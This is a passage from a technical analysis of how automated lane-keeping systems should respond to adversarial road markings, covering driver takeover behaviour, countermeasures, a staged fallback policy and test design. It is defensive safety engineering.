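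Participants in that study were free to refuse, and they ignored 9 of 240 requests. If the robot explained itself only when asked, they complied less often when its information was unreliable. The wider evidence on ignored warnings is mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which frequent false collision warnings made drivers less likely to respond, and others in which the false warnings made no difference.

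Repetition alone doesn't necessarily erode trust either. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021) cite work by Hergeth and colleagues in which the first takeover request lowered trust sharply, but trust then rose between the first and the eighth. In their own study, 42 people watched videos of an automated car that handled 95%, 80% or 70% of situations correctly, and their stated trust quickly adjusted to its performance.

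Losing some trust can also make drivers safer. *Do you trust me?* cites research that links higher trust to slower takeovers and to drivers who do nothing. Drivers with lower trust start more takeovers themselves. But a driver who trusts the system too little may stop using it. *Do driver's characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers use partial automation?* reports a survey in which 76% of respondents said they disengage partial automation when they do not trust it. An attacker who provokes enough needless requests might therefore lead drivers to leave lane keeping off permanently.

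The experiments are too short to show whether this would happen. Participants in Chen and Liu's study received ten false requests over two sessions. A commuter who passes the same marking twice a day would receive that many in a week, always in the same place. Nobody in these studies faced anything similar. The commuter might learn to take over early at that spot or to ignore the request.

### An assumed case: one marking on a busy road

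The following numbers are assumptions for illustration. Suppose 20,000 cars a day pass a marking, 5% of them have an affected lane-keeping system switched on, and the marking makes every such system request a takeover. That produces

20,000 × 0.05 = 1,000 requests a day.

If 1% of drivers do not respond and their cars then stop in the lane, 10 cars a day stop in traffic.

The result depends heavily on the share of unanswered requests. The next table compares the assumed 1% with the shares in two of the experiments. Neither experiment measured how often ordinary owners fail to respond, because Taylor and colleagues allowed people to refuse and DEKRA's participants had never used such a car.

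| Share of requests unanswered | Basis | Cars stopping per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Assumption | 10 |
| 3.75% | 9 of 240 requests, Taylor and colleagues | About 38 |
| 8.2% | 4 of 49 people, DEKRA | About 82 |

A road that carries 20,000 cars a day carries about 140 every ten minutes on average. Even if only 10 cars a day stop, for ten minutes each, roughly 1,400 others will pass a stopped car or queue behind it.

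The other 990 drivers take over, most of them probably without trouble, but they may then be at greater risk. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* notes that it is unclear how far disengaging automation raises or lowers the risk of an accident compared with leaving it on. In an attack, the effect probably depends on where the takeover happens, because taking over is far easier on a straight, quiet road than in a bend with heavy traffic.

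### Countermeasures and their costs

The table shows several countermeasures applied to the assumed case, again with 1% of requests unanswered. It also assumes that traffic is even throughout the day and that a second source of lane position works in 90% of passes.

| Situation | Requests per day | Cars stopping per day |
|---|---|---|
| One marking, no countermeasure | 1,000 | 10 |
| Five markings in a row, no countermeasure | About 5,000 | About 50 |
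| Five markings, re-engagement delayed until the car has passed them all | 1,000 | 10 |
| One marking, second source of lane position | 100 | 1 |
| One marking, removed after six hours | 250 | 2 or 3 |

**Delayed re-engagement** keeps lane keeping off for a set time after an abstention. It spares the driver a rapid series of handovers, but it does not stop a single marking from causing a handover, and it prolongs the effect of each marking. At 30 m/s, a five-minute delay turns a disturbance of a few seconds into 9 km without lane keeping. Regulation 157's bar on reactivation after a minimal-risk maneuver has a worse version of this drawback because it lasts until the next engine start. A delay of about a minute, or 1.8 km, would prevent most rapid switching and leave the driver without lane keeping for a much shorter distance.

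**A limit on repeated switching** turns the system off for the rest of the trip after several abstentions. The driver then knows who is steering, which is better than having the system repeatedly re-engage and disengage. But ordinary false alarms also count toward the limit. With three false alarms an hour, as in the earlier example, a limit of three abstentions per trip would end lane keeping after about an hour on clean roads.

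Counting only alarms close together reduces this problem. If false alarms occur independently at three an hour, the average number in ten minutes is 0.5, and the chance of three or more is

1 − e^(−0.5) × (1 + 0.5 + 0.5²/2) = 1.4%.

Real false alarms tend to cluster, for instance on a badly repaired road, so the true figure would be higher. An attacker could also trigger the limit by placing a few markings close together. Switching the system off for several minutes therefore makes more sense than switching it off for the whole trip.

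**A longer hold backed by a second sensor** is the only one of these measures that can let the car get past the marking without involving the driver. The 96 m patch in one of the OpenPilot simulations began to affect the system about 40 m before the car reached it, so a car would have to cover some 136 m without trusting its camera, which takes 4.5 s at 30 m/s. A hold alone can do that on a straight road, but in an unforeseen bend the car would also need lidar, or a precise map with reliable positioning. Adding this second source costs more than a software change, and the attacker may try to disrupt it too, although that takes additional equipment.

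Extending the hold *without* a second source would be a mistake. It would reduce disengagements by letting cars steer for longer on an estimate that may no longer match the road. Extending the hold also raises a legal difficulty at Level 3, where the system must request a takeover as soon as it detects an event that requires one. The manufacturer would have to argue that no such event has occurred because the system can still establish its lane position without the camera.

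**Shared reports of alarm locations** let later cars prepare. In the assumed case, an affected car passes every 1.4 minutes on average, so five reports would arrive in about seven minutes. The next car's system could then request a takeover well before the marking, or switch early to its second source. Drivers would still have to take over, but with more time and at a better place.

The reports need a data connection and reveal where people drive. An attacker who can send convincing false reports can also interrupt lane keeping on a road without physically altering it. Requiring reports from several authenticated cars makes this harder but delays the warning. A false warning is unlikely to cause a crash by itself. In the simulator study *Influences of Vehicle Communication on Human Driving Reactions*, more than two-thirds of drivers took their foot off the accelerator after a false warning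 sent between vehicles, but only 6.2% braked.

**Removing the marking** ends the attack for every car, including cars without a detector, which the marking might otherwise steer out of the lane. It requires a crew and often a lane closure, which slows traffic and endangers the workers. The authority also has to decide which reports to send a crew to. At 30 m/s, three false alarms an hour means one harmless spot that triggers an alarm every 36 km, or about 140 on a 5,000 km road network. Staff could sort most of these from camera images, and repainting the worst ones would also reduce ordinary false alarms. An attacker can put a new marking in the same place, so the authority has to keep watching the location after the crew leaves.

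The second sensor best protects an individual car, and removal protects everyone else. Delays and limits are easy to add, but they mainly make repeated handovers less confusing, and both lengthen the outage an attacker can cause. Shared reports are worth the effort mainly because they show the road authority where to look.

### When a system learns to ignore alarms

A system could learn to treat a place as harmless after hundreds of cars report an alarm there and nothing bad happens. This would remove many needless takeovers at road repairs, but an attacker could exploit it by first using a marking that only causes alarms and then, once cars have learned to ignore alarms there, using one that alters their steering. A detector that becomes less sensitive whenever alarms are frequent has the same weakness, and so does a driver who has learned to dismiss takeover requests.

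A lack of accidents is poor evidence that a place is safe, because drivers may have prevented them by taking over. An exception should rest on something the marking cannot influence, such as an inspection by a road crew or repeated agreement between the camera's lane estimate and a second sensor. It should apply only to that marking as it looked when it was checked, and expire after a few weeks or as soon as the marking's appearance changes. Small changes in light or wear would then often cancel the exception needlessly, but a few extra alarms are acceptable.

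A safer option for a system with a second source of lane position is to record that an alarm is likely at a certain place but still reject the camera's lane estimate there on every pass. The system steers by the second source and issues a takeover request only if that source fails too. An attacker who replaced a harmless marking with one designed to steer the car would gain nothing, because the system would not be using the camera's estimate at that place.

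## Combining the responses into one policy and testing it

A complete policy links the hold, the takeover request and the minimal-risk maneuver, and sets the conditions for moving from one to the next and back to normal steering. A brief hold usually goes unnoticed, a takeover request interrupts the driver, and a stop on a highway endangers other people. The policy should therefore require stronger evidence for the more disruptive or dangerous responses, as far as the approval rules and the remaining room in the lane allow.

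### How likely an error has to be

Let *p* be the chance that the lane estimate is dangerously wrong, *C* the harm if it is and the system continues, *A* the cost of a response, and *r* the share of the harm that the response fails to prevent. Continuing costs *pC* on average, and responding costs *A* + *prC*. Responding is therefore better when

*p* > *A* / ((1 − *r*) × *C*).

Suppose a handover to the driver has a penalty of 1, *C* is 200 on the same scale, and *r* is 0.5. The handover is then worthwhile if *p* is above 1/100 = 0.01. A brief hold with a penalty of 0.005 is worthwhile if *p* is above just 0.00005.

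Now suppose the system raises one false alarm per 100 km and meets one real patch per million km, which it always detects. In a million km it raises 10,000 false alarms and one correct alarm, so *p* after an alarm is about 0.0001. That justifies a hold but not a handover, which would need a *p* about 100 times higher. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) describes the same effect in collision warnings. Collisions are so rare that most alarms are false even when the detector is good.

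The case for the hold is not strong either, because *p* is only twice the threshold. With these values, the hold has to prevent at least a quarter of the harm to be worthwhile. It should do so on a straight road, but perhaps not in an unforeseen bend at highway speed, where the hold lasts little more than a second.

The chance *p* should also include dangerous errors that no attacker caused, such as those from shadows or road damage. If the system detected ten of these errors for every patch, *p* would rise to about 0.001, which is still too low to justify a handover.

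### Gathering evidence during the hold

The hold gives the system time to check whether an alarm is real. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds of a dangerous error by how often that evidence appears with a real patch divided by how often it appears with a false alarm.

For illustration, assume that 90% of real patches and 10% of false alarms outlast a persistence check. Assume also that a second source of lane position disagrees with the camera for 95% of real patches and 0.5% of false alarms.

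| Evidence after the alarm | Odds multiplied by | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Alarm persists | 0.90 / 0.10 = 9 | 0.0009 |
| Second source disagrees | 0.95 / 0.005 = 190 | 0.019 |
| Alarm persists and second source disagrees | 1,710 | 0.15 |
| Second source agrees | 0.05 / 0.995 = 0.05 | 0.000005 |

The fourth row assumes that the two kinds of evidence are independent.

Persistence alone does not justify a handover here, and the assumed 10% may be optimistic, since a road repair can trigger the alarm for as long as it is in view. For a rough comparison, *LSRE* (2025) presents a detector of dangerous traffic situations whose filter over time reduced the share of frames with a false alarm from 8.29% to 0.98% in 30 minutes of normal simulated driving. The second source is much more useful than persistence, because its disagreement raises *p* above the handover threshold and its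 agreement lowers *p* enough for the system to end the hold.

Once a hold is running, a handover is worthwhile only if it prevents enough additional harm. If the hold alone leaves 50% of the harm and a hold followed by a handover leaves 10%, the threshold for a handover becomes 1 / ((0.5 − 0.1) × 200) = 0.0125. The probability of an error after a disagreement is still above this threshold.

The next table totals the harm over a million km. In its last row, the hold ends if the second source agrees, so the 5% of patches that source misses cause their full harm.

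| Rule | Cost of responses | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore every alarm | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Hold on every alarm | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Hand over on every alarm | 10,001 | 100 | 10,101 |
| Hold on every alarm, hand over if the second source disagrees | 101 | 29 | 130 |

The difference between 150 and 130 depends on the assumed values and could easily reverse, but handing over on every alarm remains by far the worst rule unless false alarms become much rarer or patches much more common.

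The lane status on a production car's display would be a poor basis for these decisions. Yang and colleagues estimate that it showed "not detected" in only 47% of the seconds in which the markings were hard to perceive. When it showed "not detected", the markings were hard to perceive only 30% of the time. Their recordings come from difficult driving, and they expect the 30% figure to be lower on ordinary roads.

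### Why an attacker makes *p* unstable

One patch per million km is an average over a whole road network. On a road where someone has laid a patch, every passing car encounters it, so the true *p* there is far higher than the system assumes.

An attacker can also lower the system's estimate of *p*. If harmless markings make false alarms ten times as frequent, *p* after an alarm falls to 0.00001, and a system that recalculated *p* from recent experience would stop holding. Other markings might persist long enough to cause a handover without bending the lane estimate, in which case the system would treat *p* as high when it is close to zero.

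The system should therefore hold on every alarm, whatever its recent experience, and base the handover on a second source of lane position.

If the alarm persists, the hold is running out and there is no second source, the system should hand over, even though most of these handovers will be needless. Under the formula, going back to the suspect lane estimate is better than a handover at a *p* of 0.0009. But the approval rules require a request or a notice once the system has detected the problem, and if the system went back to the estimate, an attacker would soon learn that a patch only has to outlast the hold.

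### Five states and the changes between them

The policy has five states: normal, hold with reduced speed, takeover request, minimal-risk maneuver and locked out. The ten-second wait and the lockout until the next engine start come from UNECE Regulation 157. The other time limits below are proposals that need testing.

| Change of state | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal to hold | Alarm score reaches its limit | Same |
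| Hold to normal | Camera passes all checks for 1 s | Second source confirms the camera within 0.5 s |
| Hold to takeover request | Alarm still on after 0.5 s, second source disagrees, or less than 3 s of hold left | Second source disagrees, or no confirmation within 0.5 s |
| Takeover request to locked out | Driver takes over | Same |
| Takeover request to minimal-risk maneuver | No response when the trusted distance left equals the stopping distance | No response after 10 s, or at once after a declared severe failure |
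| Minimal-risk maneuver to locked out | Car has stopped or driver takes over | Same |
| Locked out to normal | One minute after a takeover; after a maneuver, when the driver switches the system on | Driver reactivates after at least one minute; after a maneuver, only at the next engine start |

During the hold the system brakes gently, at no more than 2 m/s². In half a second this reduces the speed by at most 1 m/s, so a false alarm hardly disturbs anyone. If the alarm is real, the system continues braking after the takeover request.

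At Level 2, the limit of 3 s of remaining hold makes the system's response depend on the road. On a straight highway, the system can spend half a second checking the alarm. Where an unforeseen bend could end the hold within about a second, it sends the request immediately, because giving the driver more time matters more than confirming the alarm.

The half-second check depends on how the manufacturer defines the problem. At Level 2, the manufacturer would have to define the system boundary as exceeded only once the alarm is confirmed, and show a visual notice from the start of the hold. At Level 3, it would have to argue that the second source makes a takeover request unnecessary for now. An authority might reject either argument, and the request would then have to come at the start of the hold.

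A system that returns to normal control too easily could switch back and forth at every marking. To prevent this, the research system *AutoAgent0* (2026) resumes normal control after a recovery maneuver only when a newly proposed plan passes the safety check. If no plan passes, it brakes without the assurance that the check provides. Another research system, *Causal Scene Narration* (2026), sets a minimum time in the fallback, during which the car drives 40% slower and does not change lanes automatically. The proposed policy uses both ideas by requiring the camera to pass its checks again and making the lockout after a takeover last at least a minute.

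Looking ahead can also help the system change state in time. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a monitor that predicts the next several steps before the car carries out a command. If any predicted step is unsafe, the car instead follows its lane cautiously at reduced speed. A lane-keeping system could similarly predict when its hold will run out. Predicting further ahead would give earlier warnings but also more needless ones, because distant predictions are less certain.

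A separate collision monitor should keep running in every state. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) presents one that runs on low-cost hardware such as microcontrollers. It has its own lidar, checks the area around the planned path at each scan, and can stop the car by itself. Such a monitor could prevent a crash if the policy fails, but it takes the planned path as given and does not determine where the lane is.

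### The full Level 3 timeline

At Level 3, the system must keep steering for a long distance if the driver doesn't answer a takeover request. The table shows two versions for a car traveling at 30 m/s when it issues the request. In one, the car keeps its speed for ten seconds and then brakes to a stop at 4 m/s². In the other, it first slows at 2 m/s² to 15 m/s.

| Event | Constant speed during the wait | Slowing to 15 m/s |
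|---|---|---|
| Takeover request | 0 s, 0 m | 0 s, 0 m |
| Latest escalation of the request | 4 s, 120 m | 4 s, 104 m |
| Earliest start of the minimal-risk maneuver | 10 s, 300 m | 10 s, 206 m |
| Standstill | 17.5 s, 412.5 m | 13.75 s, 234 m |

A hold alone cannot cover either version, because it lasts only about 211 m even on a straight highway. On a perfectly straight road, the stored heading would have to be accurate to 0.10° to keep the car in its lane for 412.5 m. A gyroscope error of 0.1° per second would by itself move the car 2.6 m sideways during the ten-second wait.

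Slowing down nearly halves the distance, so it makes sense even with a second source. The drawback is that the car is then travelling at 15 m/s in highway traffic, so the system should slow gradually and switch on its hazard lights if the rules allow them at that stage.

The camera may become usable again before the wait ends. At 30 m/s, the car would clear the 96 m patch from the OpenPilot simulations after about 4.5 s. If the camera's estimate then passes all its checks and agrees with the second source, the system could steer by it for the rest of the wait. The system still could not withdraw the takeover request, and a designer could not rely on this recovery, because an attacker can lay a longer patch or several in a row.

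### Flaws in published evaluations

A common flaw in published tests of monitors and fallbacks is counting frames instead of alarms, which hides how many needless takeover requests a driver would get. The 0.98% false-alarm rate in *LSRE* corresponds to about 18 s of false alarms in 30 minutes, which could be one long alarm or dozens of short ones.

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, count events instead. They developed monitors that predict whether a driving network's planned path will lead to a collision. They count a run of consecutive alarms as one event, and they consider that event false if no dangerous plan occurs during the run or within the next 3 seconds. With one false alarm every two minutes, their best monitor detected 34% to 54% of the dangerous episodes, depending on the driving network. With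 one every 30 seconds, it detected 71% to 84%. They note that their 50 minutes of test driving cannot establish a rate as low as one false alarm per hour.

Tests that contain only dangerous situations do not show the drawbacks of false alarms. In a separate experiment by Xiong and colleagues, the simulated car braked to a standstill as soon as the monitor raised an alarm. This reduced the collision rate from 63.9% to 23.7%. Every scenario was dangerous by design, so the test would barely have penalized a monitor that always braked. Xiong and colleagues say the experiment could not measure the effect on normal driving.

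A fallback can also go untested without the overall score showing it. In *Causal Scene Narration*, the two conditions for switching to the slower fallback never occurred on the benchmark. The supervisor's entire effect came from limits on steering and acceleration that also applied in normal driving. The paper reports this, but a reader who saw only the final score might attribute the effect to the fallback. Every evaluation should therefore state how often the system entered each state.

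A complex monitor may add nothing to a simple one. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested monitors for LaneSegNet, a network that maps nearby lanes from seven cameras. The task was to predict which frames would have an average lane error above 0.5 m. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a monitor that used the network's internal signals scored 0.780. One that used only the predicted lanes scored 0.825, and adding the internal signals did not improve it. Even the better monitor flagged a third of all frames, far too many for a system that has to act on each alarm.

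*End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (2021) reports that its modified version of OpenPilot stayed centered on a clean, straight highway. It does not give a false-alarm rate, meaning how often the confidence threshold would trigger braking on ordinary roads.

### Simulated drives with patches and on clean roads

The first tests should run in a closed-loop simulation, where the car's steering and braking change what the camera captures next. Recorded video can't be used to test whether a hold works, because the policy's commands can't change the path the recorded car took.

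The test should cover the same routes with and without a patch, including straight roads, bends the car cannot foresee, worn markings and ordinary road repairs. The runs without a patch are an essential baseline, because some accidents happen without an attack and should not be attributed to one. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, OpenPilot had an accident in 12 of 120 attack-free runs, ten of them when the car ahead suddenly braked to a stop.

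Testers should also force the system to abstain at random moments on clean roads, to measure how well the hold and the stop work independently of the detector. A learned fallback that Chen and colleagues tried shows why such tests are needed. When an attack falsified the distance to the car ahead, the fallback almost eliminated collisions with that car. But 65.83% of runs ended with the attacked car leaving its lane or hitting a car alongside, up from 17.5% with no safeguards. This happened even though the fallback had sensor data that the attack could not affect.

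Some published fallback tests check that the responses come in the right order. *Simulation-Based Application of Safety of The Intended Functionality to Mitigate Foreseeable Misuse* (2025) uses a list of yes-or-no questions for a car that encounters unclear markings while changing lanes, such as whether the system requests a takeover after the driver ignores a warning, and whether it then performs a minimal-risk maneuver. Patel (2025), in *Simulation-based Testing of Foreseeable Misuse by the Driver*, simulates a driver who may fail to take over in time, in which case the car should keep its lane and stop at the roadside.

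An abstaining system could complete every step in the right order while the car stands across two lanes. The test therefore has to run the whole sequence with the camera's lane estimate rejected and record the car's true position throughout.

### Attacks on the alarm itself

An attack test needs a clear definition of success before it starts, especially when the attacker wants to cause a disengagement rather than a crash. *SaSeVAL* (Wolschke, Sangchoolie and colleagues, 2021) offers a suitable format, in which each attack description names the safety goal at risk, the starting situation, the expected countermeasure, and what counts as success or failure. The safety goal determines how quickly the system must react.

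They applied the format to an automated car that receives radio messages about a construction site and returns control to the driver. They described 23 attacks and treated disengagement problems as safety problems. On the car industry's scale from A to D, where D is the most serious, they rated missing takeover warnings and repeated switches of control as C, and too many unintended warnings as B. They did not carry out the attacks, and none of the attacks involved a road patch.

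The same format works for road markings:

| Attack | Expected behavior | The attack succeeds if |
|---|---|---|
| A patch bends the lane estimate but keeps the alarm score low | The second source reveals the error | The car leaves its lane without an alarm |
| An ordinary-looking marking triggers the alarm at the start of a bend | The car passes it using the second source | The system requests a takeover or stops |
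| Several markings trigger the alarm within a minute | At most one takeover request, then a lockout | The driver receives repeated requests |
| A steering patch replaces a marking that was harmless for weeks | The system still rejects the camera's estimate there | The car follows the patch |

The testers should know the complete policy, including its time limits, and design the markings to defeat it. They should also look for the smallest marking that causes a disengagement, because a system that disengages only for a lane-wide patch is much safer than one that disengages for a strip of tape.

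The time limit depends on the size of the steering error. On a highway, an error of 1 m/s² leaves only 0.86 s to begin an equal correction, so an alarm after one second is too late, even if the patch is logged as detected.

### Driver trials with unexpected alarms

Most takeover experiments measure drivers who know that a request is coming. In the simulator study of adaptive time budgets, Liang and colleagues told drivers to respond promptly and issued each of the nine requests 30 to 60 s after the automation started. That design works for comparing traffic conditions, but the results probably underestimate how long unprepared drivers take to respond and how often they don't respond at all.

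Researchers testing this policy should begin with a long, uneventful drive, ideally an hour or more, and should not tell drivers that the study is about takeovers. Drivers should be able to do whatever the system would allow on a real trip. The first request should come on an ordinary stretch of road with clear markings, as it would at most road patches. Afterward, the researchers can explain the study's purpose and ask drivers why they responded as they did.

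The first request matters most, and each driver can be tested on it only once, so the trial needs many people. If all *n* drivers respond, the true share of unanswered first requests is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Showing that this share is below 1% therefore takes about 300 drivers, all responding. A smaller group should then continue for several weeks and receive repeated false requests at the same place, to test whether drivers learn to ignore them.

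The measurements should continue after the driver takes over. *Impact of Level 2/3 Automated Driving Technology on Road Work Zone Safety* (2025) uses a traffic model in which the driver's performance is reduced just after a takeover and recovers at a constant rate. If performance started at 60% of normal and rose by 5 percentage points a second, recovery would take 8 s. These values are only an example, but they suggest recording lane position for at least 10 to 15 s after the takeover.

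### Acceptance measures

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) argues that a good monitor should make a system safer without making it less available. For lane keeping, four measures cover both safety and availability.

| Measure | What to count |
|---|---|
| Lane departures | Each time a tire touches a lane line, including during a hold or a stop |
| Needless requests per 1,000 km | Takeover requests when the camera's lane estimate was good enough to steer by, counted as events |
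| Unanswered requests | Share of requests with no deliberate steering or braking within 10 s |
| Stops in live lanes | Each automatic stop outside a shoulder or other safe place |

Each result should include the system's version and the road conditions. It should also give the length of each interruption, because the total interruption time can be misleading. Yang and colleagues found that Toyota's display showed "not detected" in 31% of seconds on clear markings but only 21% on faded ones. It switched to that status about equally often on both, but seemed to switch back sooner on faded markings.

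The false alarm rate affects how often the car makes needless requests and stops. If a Level 3 car has one false alarm per 100 km, each leads to a request, and 1% of requests go unanswered, the car makes one needless stop every 10,000 km. With the second source assumed earlier, only 0.5% of false alarms lead to a request. This reduces needless requests from 10 to 0.05 per 1,000 km, and needless stops to one every 2 million km.

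By the same 3/*n* rule, showing that the rate is below 0.05 per 1,000 km takes 60,000 km of driving without a needless request. *OpenLKA* (2025), a public collection of data from 62 production models, covers 389.1 hours. At an assumed average of 60 km/h, that is about 23,000 km, so even a test with no needless requests would show only that the rate is below 0.13 per 1,000 km. The collection includes bad weather and worn markings, so it is a demanding test of the camera and detector. A manufacturer would need its own recordings to test the second source as well.

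Some problems will appear only after the cars are on sale. UNECE's Regulation 171 requires yearly counts of deactivations, which could show whether a Level 2 system's rate is rising, provided the manufacturer counts patch alarms separately. A map of where they occur would be even more useful, because an attack may barely change the national average while stopping cars every day on one road.
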